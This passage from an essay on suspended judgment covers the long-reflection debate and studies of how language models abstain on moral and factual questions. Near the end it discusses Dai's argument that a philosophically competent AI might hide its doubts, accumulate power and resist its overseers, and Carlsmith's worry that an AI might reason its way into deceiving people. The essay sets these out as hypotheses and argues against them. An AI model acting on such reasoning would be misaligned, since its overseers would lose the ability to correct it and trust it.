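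Another member, whose own department runs the swimming test, asks for nine out of ten instead of eight, confirmed by a second laboratory. This might be fair. If the inventors developed their method using the same ten drugs, its success means less than the committee assumed when it set the standard. The chair asks whether the member would also have wanted a second laboratory if the method had identified only five. He admits that he would have accepted that result without one. The committee votes to end the swimming test, and records that it will reopen the question if the cell method misses a drug that later proves to help patients.

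## A collective delay before irreversible choices: the long reflection

The university committee can bring back the swimming test if the cell method misses a useful drug, but humanity may one day face choices that nobody can take back. For example, if someone launched self-replicating spacecraft toward distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe would eventually carry them beyond the reach of any later message. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who helped write *Moral Uncertainty*, propose that humanity put off such choices until it has a much better idea of what is valuable. They call this period the long reflection.

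MacAskill's main reason for a long reflection is that even the best past moral thinkers made serious mistakes. In a 2018 interview excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally committed, yet thought slavery justified. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes as serious as that, and people who settled the galaxy now might take those mistakes with them.

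Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) makes the long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity would first reach "existential security", meaning that the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent loss of its prospects, is low and stays low. It would then reflect, and afterwards act on its conclusions. Security comes first because a long delay while the risk is high would make such a catastrophe much more likely. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million.

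### How long, and what has to wait

The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists several proposed lengths. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once said perhaps a million. In another interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years, and compared this to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is proportionally the same as seven hours of an eighty-year life. These figures are all guesses, since nobody knows how quickly moral inquiry progresses.

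Ord would let humanity act before it finished reflecting, a qualification that many summaries leave out. Before each bold and potentially irreversible step, humanity would need enough confidence in "the broad shape of what we are aiming at". Ordinary life and progress in most fields would continue. Ord compares the process to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects lasted for centuries. On this reading, the long reflection resembles the threshold rule for judgment, with a very high penalty for error on a few enormous decisions and a much lower one elsewhere.

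### How it would end

Ord hopes for a final answer about which future is best. In a passage quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), he says this might be the true answer or, if there is no moral truth, the one people would reach through an ideal process of reflection. If neither is available, he would settle for the best conciliation among the remaining views. Yannick Muehlhaeuser turned these hopes into conditions for ending the reflection, in a discussion that appears in Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024).

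The clearest condition for ending the long reflection is agreement, meaning that humanity is highly confident in one moral view, or in several compatible ones, and knows how to put them into practice. But agreement can also come from silencing dissenters or leaving them out. *Reading List Preview* warns that committed reflectors may come to believe that people disagree with them only through lack of reflection. They could then declare agreement at any time by not counting anyone who still objected. The same essay also asks whether humanity can be said to have chosen the Renaissance, since most people took no part in it.

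If people settle into different views that can coexist, Muehlhaeuser would have them negotiate a framework in which each group can pursue its own idea of the good. MacAskill has suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, which he estimates would give each person about a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. This works well if one group wants art and another wants bliss, but less well if one group considers another's use of its galaxies catastrophic.

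The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an example of such a conflict in *For A Deep Reflection*. Totalists in population ethics add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists count only how far each life is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the totalists plan to create a million minds with a welfare of 1 each. Totalists would count this as a gain of a million units of value, and critical-level theorists as a loss of a million, no matter how far away the minds were. The two groups could still make a deal. If the totalists used the same resources for 300,000 minds with a welfare of 3 each, they would get 900,000 units and the critical-level theorists would count a gain of 300,000. The totalists would need about a ninth more territory to make up for the 100,000 units they lost. Unfortunately, anyone who expected such compensation would have a reason to threaten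 to create barely happy minds they didn't even want.

Muehlhaeuser thinks people may well reach neither agreement nor a stable set of compatible views, and that this outcome is the most important one to prepare for. A time limit would prevent endless deferral, but nobody knows in advance how long it should be. Muehlhaeuser therefore suggests also measuring how much people still change their minds in response to new information and arguments, and continuing the reflection while they do.

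That measure is easy to misread. If a tenth of the population switched from one view to another and another tenth switched the opposite way, each view would have as many supporters as before, even though a fifth of the people had changed their minds. A low reading could also mean that people hadn't heard the arguments. In a slaveholding society where nobody had heard an abolitionist, hardly anyone would be changing their mind about slavery, but they wouldn't have finished thinking about it. People could also lie about their views, with those eager to leave for other stars claiming to be immovable and those who wanted more time claiming to be wavering. It would be better to give randomly chosen people the strongest new arguments from every side and see whether their opinions changed, though someone would have to choose the arguments.

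Muehlhaeuser would also wait for answers to certain key questions, such as those about consciousness, which could keep humanity waiting indefinitely.

If the deadline passes without agreement, everyone would follow a fallback agreed in advance. Muehlhaeuser mentions dividing resources among groups or giving control to the coalition that wins a vote. The choice between these affects how people behave long before the deadline. If the winner of a vote takes everything, a coalition with 55% of the votes can simply wait, with no selfish reason to offer the others anything. If each group receives a share in proportion to its size, minorities are safer, but every group has a reason to grow before the count, and could do so very quickly if digital people count and can be copied. Fixing the shares at the start would remove that incentive, but it would also make that day's distribution of power permanent.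 Fixed shares still seem the least bad option, because a group with a guaranteed share risks less by listening to the others.

### Would it need a world government?

The economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection a crazy idea. He points out that many irreversible changes happen without anyone choosing them. People make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are very hard to undo. Nobody decided, for example, that cities should depend on cars. Hanson argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war does, and that this would amount to world government.

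Ord replied to Hanson in 2026, in a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He said that Hanson was attacking a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until it was proved safe or the reflection was over. They were concerned with radical steps such as spreading through the galaxy or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). *The Precipice* also suggests keeping binding international rules to the minimum needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

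This reply answers the objection that everything would have to stop. But a society that regulates only a few dramatic steps can still drift into a condition it cannot leave. The narrower proposal protects humanity much less from habits that slowly make some futures unthinkable than from reckless launches.

Even a short list of forbidden steps would need enforcement. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker argues that breaking the agreement could be selfishly rational. Suppose ten groups would each get a tenth of the universe after reflecting, and reflection would double the value of each share. If the whole universe is worth 100 without reflection, each group can expect 20 by waiting. A group that left early and seized half would get 50, even though it used its half less wisely. Waiting looks even worse because each group knows the others face the same temptation.

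*Viatopia and Buy-In* takes a more optimistic view of human motives, arguing that most people do not try to maximise anything and are content once their main needs are met. Advanced AI could provide enough to more than satisfy nearly everyone, and guardrails could prevent catastrophes. This seems right about most people, and their contentment would make a long delay much easier to accept. But a few people are never satisfied, and a single group with the right spacecraft could end the reflection for everybody.

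Stocker also asks whether the delay would be fair to the people who live through it. He counts about 500 generations in 10,000 years and quotes the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat the living as pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. This objection is weak if the delay covers only intergalactic travel, which few people will miss, but much stronger if it covers medicine. Ending biological ageing might change society irreversibly, but a government that banned it for a thousand years while philosophers deliberated would be asking people to die for the inquiry.

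### Keeping options open can close them

The long reflection is meant to preserve option value, the worth of leaving a choice to people who will be better informed. Option value gives individuals a reason to prefer acts they can undo, but the institutions that keep humanity's options open may themselves be hard to undo. Stocker notes that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power, and that MacAskill imagines people enhancing their intelligence before or during the reflection. But the reflection was supposed to decide whether to do these very things. The EA Forum entry concludes that it may be a mistake to think of security and reflection as separate stages.

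Hanson adds that people would grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker is more sympathetic to the long reflection but has a similar worry. He asks why humanity would want to stop if it could carry on a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years.

Ord considers the principle that humanity should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in, but prefers a softer approach. Instead of forbidding a dangerous option outright, people could delay their ability to choose it or require a large supermajority, as constitutions do for amendments. They could then avoid destroying themselves through carelessness without binding their descendants absolutely.

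A supermajority rule still favours whatever happens when people fail to agree. If ending the reflection takes 90% of the vote, just over 10% can prolong it indefinitely, and if renewing it each century takes 90%, the same minority can end it. Fertility clinics face a small version of this problem when they decide what happens to the embryos of couples who never reply. For steps that really cannot be reversed, the rule should probably favour waiting, since a society that has waited too long can still act. But the case for such a rule weakens as the list of forbidden steps grows.

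Lukas Gloor raises a different doubt about option value in a 2018 essay that MichaelA quotes. Some people argue that even those who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness should work to prevent extinction, because wiser descendants can decide later whether to settle space. Gloor replies that this assumes careful and compassionate people will be in charge, in which case most of the terrible outcomes will already have been avoided. The danger lies in futures where such people have no control and events pass a point of no return. The value of keeping an option open depends on the judgment of whoever ends up deciding, so influencing who decides can matter more than keeping the option open.

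### Whether a quiet society would think well

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), Larks argues that removing the pressures of ordinary life could make people worse at reasoning. A tribe with absurd beliefs about hunting goes hungry, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. Larks thinks such practical work also trains people to follow an argument and accept correction, habits they can use in moral philosophy. Without war, growth or expansion, ideas would spread because they were enjoyable or because believers punished doubters. People who could no longer get richer by producing more would compete over fixed resources, using moral arguments as weapons.

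Larks admits that MacAskill and Ord do not clearly prohibit growth, and presents the argument as a warning about how later generations might carry out the plan. The argument also overstates how much can be learned about morality from competition, because practical failure corrects beliefs about how to build bridges far more reliably than beliefs about justice. Slaveholding empires won many wars, and the slave trade was profitable for centuries.

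The point about moral arguments as weapons is more convincing, particularly if the reflection ends with a division of the universe, because people who expect their share to depend on the outcome will argue for their own side. Gloor, commenting on Larks's essay, also suggests that competition may keep people from adopting values too remote from what ordinarily motivates them. Stocker notes that philosophers in the long reflection might defend the society that supported them, as Aristotle defended his.

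MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* proposes letting many different societies exist, with fairly free migration between them, as a substitute for competition. If people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better. Larks replies that migration can be misleading evidence. A childless society that is slightly happier than its neighbour might attract everyone the neighbour raises, and so look superior while depending on the neighbour for all its members. MacAskill also considers limiting how populous any one country can become. But once the most attractive country reached its limit, nobody else could move there, and migration would no longer show which societies people preferred.

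Larks would have people reflect while they grow richer and settle other galaxies. A critical commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* gives a related reason. Each step of an argument may be wrong, so people who reason for a long time without testing their conclusions are likely to go astray. If an argument has twenty steps, each 95% reliable, the chance that every step is right is only about 36%. This is a good reason to try out ways of living on a small scale, but not across galaxies, where an experiment may continue after everyone has seen that it failed.

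### The price of waiting

Delay is an enormous loss on moral views that hold that value increases with the number of flourishing lives, because every year more galaxies move out of humanity's reach, along with the lives they could have supported. Ord has calculated that humanity has at most millions of years before it begins to lose an appreciable fraction of the future.

Suppose humanity would lose a thousandth of all the galaxies it could reach by delaying for a million years. By MacAskill's rough figure of ten trillion reachable galaxies, that is ten billion. Someone who cares about total value should still accept the delay if it improved what humanity did with the rest by a little more than a tenth of one percent. Views on which the delay seems terrible also imply that a mistake about how to use the galaxies would be terrible.

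Dying out while waiting is a greater danger than losing galaxies. If the annual risk is one in a million, humanity would have about a 1% chance of destroying itself during a 10,000-year reflection. At the rate supposed above, it would lose only 0.001% of the galaxies in that time. But the risk is a reason not to wait only to the extent that expansion would reduce it, and expansion could bring other dangers, such as wars between settlements that nobody can govern.

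This reasoning will not persuade people who are certain of their values, because they expect to gain nothing from reflection and so see any delay as a pure loss. It also will not persuade people who care mainly about those now alive, if the delay would deprive the living of benefits. The long reflection therefore appeals most to people who are already uncertain about their values, and its supporters would have to offer the others something else in return for waiting.

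### Shorter reflections and intermediate goals

Recent defenders have proposed a shorter delay. Bentham's Bulldog argues that once AI can do intellectual work, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in a thousand years. People could then plan how to settle space without holding back progress for centuries, and defectors would have less time to act. The argument does not depend on moral realism, since someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still make a garden more beautiful by planning it.

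Stocker had considered a similar idea and found that it raised the original problem again, because somebody would first have to build the machine, and that could be among the most consequential choices of all. In 2018 MacAskill, though sympathetic to moral realism, called it reckless to simply tell very intelligent AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred to have them supply arguments and leave the judgments to people, at least at first. But then the reflection would move at human speed and might take longer than a few years.

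MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, no longer assumes that the reflection must be long. He proposes a broader goal, "viatopia", in which society has a good chance of ending up close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. He compares viatopia to a teenager's education, which is useful before the teenager has chosen a career. Such a society might have abundant resources, little risk of catastrophe, many futures still open, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

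MacAskill's exact definition of a viatopia is less demanding than it sounds. It requires only an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and ruin is worth 0, a society with a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second qualifies, despite its high risk of ruin.

Commenters on the essay doubted that the intermediate goal is easier to identify than the final one. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. He also noted that MacAskill's list did not mention concentrated wealth or power. One answer to his question may be that people with opposed ideals often want the same things along the way, such as peace and knowledge. The omission is a more serious problem, because a small group that controlled everything could close off other options whenever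 it chose. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether the better ones are winning.

Dai (2026) takes this further in the essay Ord commented on. Dai thinks the name "long reflection" wrongly suggests that humans mainly lack time, when they are also easy to manipulate, preoccupied with status, and bad at philosophy without realising it. Dai proposes a "Long Self-Correction", in which humanity would slowly try to repair these faults, perhaps without success, before anyone builds superintelligence. Ord regards the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He says he always pictured the long reflection coming before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill did too. In his 2018 interviews, however, MacAskill already described AI systems running the economy. Ord would rather develop narrower and safer tools, such as programs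 that prove theorems, since humanity does not have to risk building anything more powerful.

Ord and Dai disagree about the order of events. Ord wants to deal with the current urgent dangers first and then reflect. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure while its faults remain, because it might end the reflection early out of shared overconfidence. Ord is less worried, partly because he would not give the reflection a formal structure. Moral progress over the past three thousand years had no such structure, and he expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

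An informal process would be harder for any one group to take over, but it would have no agreed condition for ending, and someone would still have to judge when humanity was ready. That takes metaphilosophical competence, the skill of judging how to investigate philosophical questions and when they are settled. Dai thinks people are particularly bad at telling how much of this skill they have.

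## Suspended judgment in AI systems

People already ask chatbots moral questions. A couple might ask, for example, what to do with their stored embryos. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned to write replies from enormous amounts of text. A chatbot may give a definite answer or decline to answer, and researchers call declining "abstention". Most measurements of abstention concern questions of fact, where it is easier to say when a model should abstain.

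### How often models decline to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions have a false premise or no known answer, or depend on personal opinion. Another language model decided whether each reply counted as abstaining, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had checked.

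Performance ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions to almost zero on a medical set. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in maths and science. Letting a model reason for longer gave more correct answers but generally did not help it abstain. Its reasoning often contained doubts that its final answer left out.

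The researchers suspect that training rewards definite answers. Instructions describing when to abstain helped somewhat. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how today's best models behave. But developers who reward only correct answers still give a model no reason to abstain.

The test also includes some moral dilemmas, which are harder to score. To score any reply, someone must first decide whether the model should have abstained. Deciding that a moral question is open takes a moral judgment, whereas noticing that the dog's weight is missing does not. If the designers mistakenly labelled whether slavery is wrong as a matter of opinion, a model would earn credit for having no view on it.

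### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by comparing models with people. They used 14 choices between two patients who need the same kidney and may differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time. The models, which went through the choices 60 times each, did so 0.2% to 6.2% of the time.

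Those figures compare many people with a single model, and one person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent. A second experiment is more informative because it added the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin in all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

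Flipping a coin is an ambiguous sign of suspended judgment. Someone may flip it because she cannot decide, or because she has decided that the patients have equal claims. Of the available options, only "I need more information" suggests that she would judge later. Still, a model that almost never chooses any of these options treats even the closest cases as settled.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and had the models predict ten more. The best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

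This may be a harsh test, since people can be erratic about when they hesitate. Simple statistical models trained on the same decisions were about as accurate as the best language model. A model that learned to hesitate exactly when people do would also hesitate when their reasons are bad, such as not wanting to be responsible for the result.

### Verdicts that depend on how people ask

A model can also give a firm verdict that a different wording of the question would have reversed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, a man's girlfriend asks him for a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine often makes her severely anxious, so he tries to talk her out of it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models tested blamed nobody. When the researchers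 replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four changed their verdict and blamed him.

Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question unchanged did. Retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8%.

Models that reason at length before answering also change their verdicts when their instructions vary. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, compared with 22% to 28% for ordinary models. Some of the reasoning included rechecking, in which the model tested its conclusion against the facts or considered another interpretation. When a model rechecked a dispute under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Ambiguous disputes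 probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. If so, rechecking could be a useful signal to withhold a verdict.

The models withheld a verdict in 21.0% of cases when they were given only the story, but in only 0.2% when they were told to give an explanation and then a verdict. The higher figure is approximate, because a model sorted the free-form replies and even human readers often disagreed about how to classify them. But the gap is large enough to show that measuring a model's willingness to suspend judgment requires more than one kind of prompt.

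### When "Unknown" is just another option

Abstaining more often is not always an improvement. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer models on 1,000 logic questions, each with a definite answer of true or false. With "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. They chose a meaningless option, such as "Cerulean", almost as often. One model's output described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

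Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models had been able to answer all along. Under the threshold rule for judgment, however, abstaining may have been reasonable. Someone who is 66% likely to be right expects 0.66 − 0.34λ from answering, where λ is the penalty for error. If λ is 2, this is below zero, so a cautious person would have abstained too.

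The models' explanations are harder to defend. The researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because they could not work out the answer or because the question had none. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models gave the second reason. If a chatbot told the couple that it could not tell whether their clinic's consent form was valid, they could ask a lawyer, but if it told them that nobody could know, they might not bother.

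### Saying "I am unsure" and acting on it

These experiments measure what models write, but on McGrath's account, a person who suspends judgment puts off judging until some condition is met. A chatbot that writes "this is a difficult question" may have no such condition, and writing it may not change what the chatbot does next. We can check whether it does without deciding whether a language model has beliefs. Flamini's notion of suspended acceptance helps because it concerns whether someone relies on a claim as a premise, which shows in what they do.

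Suppose a fertility clinic uses an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, to manage its storage tanks. One couple's consent form doesn't make clear whether they agreed to disposal if they stopped paying. The agent records that it is unsure what they agreed to, but then schedules the disposal because their payment is three months late, acting as if they had consented.

An agent that suspended judgment would keep the embryos frozen, write to the couple, and set a date for a member of staff to take over if they did not reply. The clinic could test its agent by giving it the same case with three forms: one that permits disposal, one that forbids it, and the unclear one. If the agent treats the unclear form the same as the one that permits disposal, its uncertainty has no effect on what it does.

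### Training a model to hesitate

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by training it on problems with known answers. A right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since abstaining also scores 0, guessing can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

Instructions alone do little to change this habit. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned 11 models of penalties as high as 100 points for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% would average 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 if it never answered.

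The Reinforced Hesitation method changes the scoring during training. A right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −λ, and "I don't know" 0. This is the scoring behind the threshold rule, so a model that could estimate its own chance of being right would do best to follow that rule. In each round, the model receives a batch of problems and a note that it may say "I don't know". It writes out its reasoning and a final response to each problem. A program scores each response against the answer key, and the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model.

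Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a small model on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. With λ at 0, it answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With λ at 1, it abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones, and got fewer than 2% wrong. With λ at 10, it abstained for a time on 97% of the easier puzzles, but later in training it answered about 90% of them. With λ at 20, it stopped answering altogether.

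The researchers then trained a larger model on difficult maths problems. The table gives its results per 100 problems, and the last three columns show how many points each version would score at different penalties.

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
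| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these three versions scores best at the penalty it was trained with. The one with the most right answers scores worst when the penalty for mistakes is high.

A single model that adjusted its caution when told the penalty would be more convenient. The researchers trained a model to do this, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained versions. This is a serious limitation for moral questions, because mistakes are worse on some questions than on others. The wife in the earlier example even had reason to use a different λ for each of the two mistakes she could make.

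When a model answers "I don't know", the question can also be passed on. In one test, each maths problem was given first to the most cautious version of the model, and to a less cautious one only if that version abstained. This got 90% of the problems right, using an average of 1.58 versions per problem. The abstention then has something like an exit condition, though it is set by the people who arranged the sequence, not by the model.

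### Questions without an answer key

Reinforced Hesitation works only if developers can score the model's answers against a correct one, and nobody can supply the correct answer to whether the couple should discard their embryos. If developers in a slaveholding society used majority opinion instead, the model would lose λ points whenever it called slavery wrong. A higher λ might train the model to withhold judgment about slavery, but never to condemn it.

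Developers could reward the model for abstaining whenever people disagree. It would then learn to have no view on whether vaccines are safe, which is the fault Simion finds in people who resist evidence. Developers could instead ask a panel to score how well the model reasons about values, which seems more promising. But the panel may prefer reasoning that resembles its own, and a model can learn to sound torn without getting better at recognising hard questions.

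Giving 0 points for "I don't know" is also less suitable outside mathematics, because leaving a maths problem unsolved does no harm, but leaving other questions unanswered can. A couple whose storage contract ends on Friday may lose a lot if their adviser has no opinion until Monday. And if their values are under-defined, there is no right or wrong answer to reward or penalise.

Mohamadi and colleagues leave for future work both questions without exact answers and ways to penalise needless abstention. Developers could meanwhile use the method for the factual parts of a moral question, such as how long embryos remain viable. We don't know whether caution learned this way would carry over to the moral parts. A version trained on medical questions stayed cautious on a medical test it had not seen, but that test also had an answer key.

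### What developers ask for

Developers also describe in writing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and that they should do so while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

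Two of the values bear on open moral questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI encouraged models to give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. A model that followed this guidance would explain the couple's options, admit what it didn't know, and leave the choice to them.

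Under the update, models should also follow relevant social norms by default. This resembles Sextus's advice to live by custom and has the same weakness, that a custom can be unjust. Respect for human agency may help if it leads a model to tell people that others reject the custom.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Model Spec philosophically similar to the old one. He complains that in many of its new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do in difficult cases. If honesty, kindness and the user's wishes all favour the same reply in an example, a model can't learn from it what to do when they conflict. This is a particular problem for suspended judgment, which people need mostly in difficult cases.

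Publishing a description also does not make a model follow it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The report compares the Spec to the written "constitution" that Anthropic, a rival developer, uses to guide its models. Such documents at least let outsiders see some of the moral questions that a company has settled for its models.

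Outsiders can also object. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people about how the company's models should behave. Their views mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company made some changes where they did not. A survey gives the public some say in which questions a model leaves open, but the public can be wrong about which ones it should.

### Would a good philosopher serve people?

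No document can cover every moral question, so a model will sometimes have to judge for itself whether a question is open. That takes metaphilosophical competence, which Wei Dai thinks people lack. Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) observes that almost nobody is trying to make sure AI systems will have it. Of the people Dai had asked, one expected that the first powerful AI would let humans copy their minds into computers, and that the copies could then do the philosophy. Another thought the problem would be easy, and a third considered it important but was better suited to other work.

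One commenter doubted that there is any right way to do philosophy and, like some critics of the long reflection, distrusted long reasoning without practical feedback. Another answered that if there is no right way, the work is more urgent, because an AI could not find the methods we would endorse just by being clever. We would need to work out those methods before handing questions over to it.

Dai has since raised a more troubling possibility, that an AI that was good at philosophy might not reliably serve people. Dai argues that philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent reasoner should be unsure, and some of the views it should take seriously imply that serving humans could be wrong. If there is an objective morality, perhaps an AI should follow it when human wishes conflict with it. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach by ideal reflection, the AI's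 real values may differ from ours. An AI that gave any credence to these views could not be certain that it should do what people want.

Dai thinks a wise person in this position would gather resources that are useful for almost any purpose, avoid moral catastrophes, and wait for moral philosophy to make more progress. A wise AI might do the same on its own behalf. Keeping options open in this way seems prudent for a couple with frozen embryos, but it seems alarming when the one doing it is an AI more capable than its owners.

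Training an AI to be loyal could therefore make it worse at philosophy. Dai suggests that it might adopt whichever theory of ethics makes loyalty look safe, or claim to be uncertain about values in general without questioning its own. It might also doubt its values but hide this. Dai describes this conclusion as recent and uncertain.

The step from doubt to independent action seems the weakest. An AI that is unsure what is right should also be unsure whether it may accumulate power without permission, which many moral views condemn and which people might never be able to reverse. Matheson's principle of moral caution implies that it should refrain. It would also have evidence against its own judgment, since its training may have given it mistaken values that it cannot detect by introspection. A human who doubts her judgment often has reason to let someone else check her work, and so does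 an AI. But this shows only that moral uncertainty can support restraint. An AI that was nearly certain its overseers were about to do something terrible could use the same principle to justify resisting them.

Someone else tentatively suggested to Dai that developers might separate the abilities that Dai combines. One system could study philosophy without acting on its conclusions, another could plan on behalf of people and institutions, and others could simply follow instructions. This division would help only if it lasted, and the planning system would need to use the philosophical results. If one of those results were that obedience is wrong, the planning system's designers would have to decide whether it should take that result into account, but keeping the systems separate would at least leave the decision to people.

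### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less worried about an AI's ultimate values. His essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is about how AI systems extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People have some shared practice in applying a word like "honest" to friends and shopkeepers, but none in applying it to a machine that can predict how each sentence will change its listener's mind. Philosophers often handle such cases with Rawls's method of fitting principles and intuitions together, and AI systems will have to do something similar.

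There may be no objectively correct way to refine our moral concepts. Different ways of refining the same moral outlook may give different answers about, for example, whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith thinks we can still care that an AI refines our concepts in our way, even if we can't say exactly what our way is. Teaching an AI to do this may be more like bringing up a child in a culture than like teaching physics.

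He divides the task into capability and disposition. A sufficiently advanced AI will know how people would extend a concept, perhaps better than they do, so he expects the main difficulty to be getting it to reason that way when it matters. This is harder in ethics because no experiment can check the results. Developers can observe which moral views people come to agree on, but agreement does not show that the views are right.

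Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to get all of philosophy right, because he doesn't want anyone to build an AI that would be trusted to run the universe. He would rather have systems that follow instructions and do not turn against people. An AI needs little philosophy to see that killing everyone is forbidden. Most philosophical mistakes are not permanent disasters, and a well-behaved AI that is unsure about a philosophical question may be able to "just ask us".

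This answers part of Dai's argument. If an AI's behaviour does not depend on its conclusions about metaethics, it can be unsure about metaethics and still be safe. But Carlsmith allows that an AI might start out committed to honesty, decide on reflection that something else outweighs it, and begin to deceive people. So he also needs a way to stop reflection from undoing the commitments that make it safe to ask an AI anything. For example, the AI could treat a few of these commitments as convictions in Gloor's sense, which it may discuss freely but does not revise on its own.

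Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. A very capable AI could influence people in ways they don't understand, and it would have to judge for itself which of these count as manipulation. It couldn't rely on asking its users, because the way it described the choice might already have shaped their answer. The question of what counts as manipulation is also more urgent than most philosophical questions about AI. People can postpone deciding how to settle space until they have better AI advisers, but those advisers will be able to manipulate them from the start.

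### Leaving the decision to people

An AI has good reason to let people decide the open moral questions that concern them. A couple facing such a question about their marriage, for example, will live with the result, and they know things about the marriage that they would not tell a chatbot. If they choose badly, they make one mistake, but a model that gives the same bad verdict to everyone could repeat that mistake with millions of couples. People can also hold one another responsible for their choices, which is harder to do with a machine.

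Having AI systems leave value questions to people fails if people defer to the systems anyway. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research in which some users rated moral advice from language models as at least as trustworthy as advice from humans. Dickerson and colleagues cite other work in which people were reluctant to give machines moral authority. Both may be true of the same person, who is reluctant to let a chatbot decide but glad to have it summarise the arguments.

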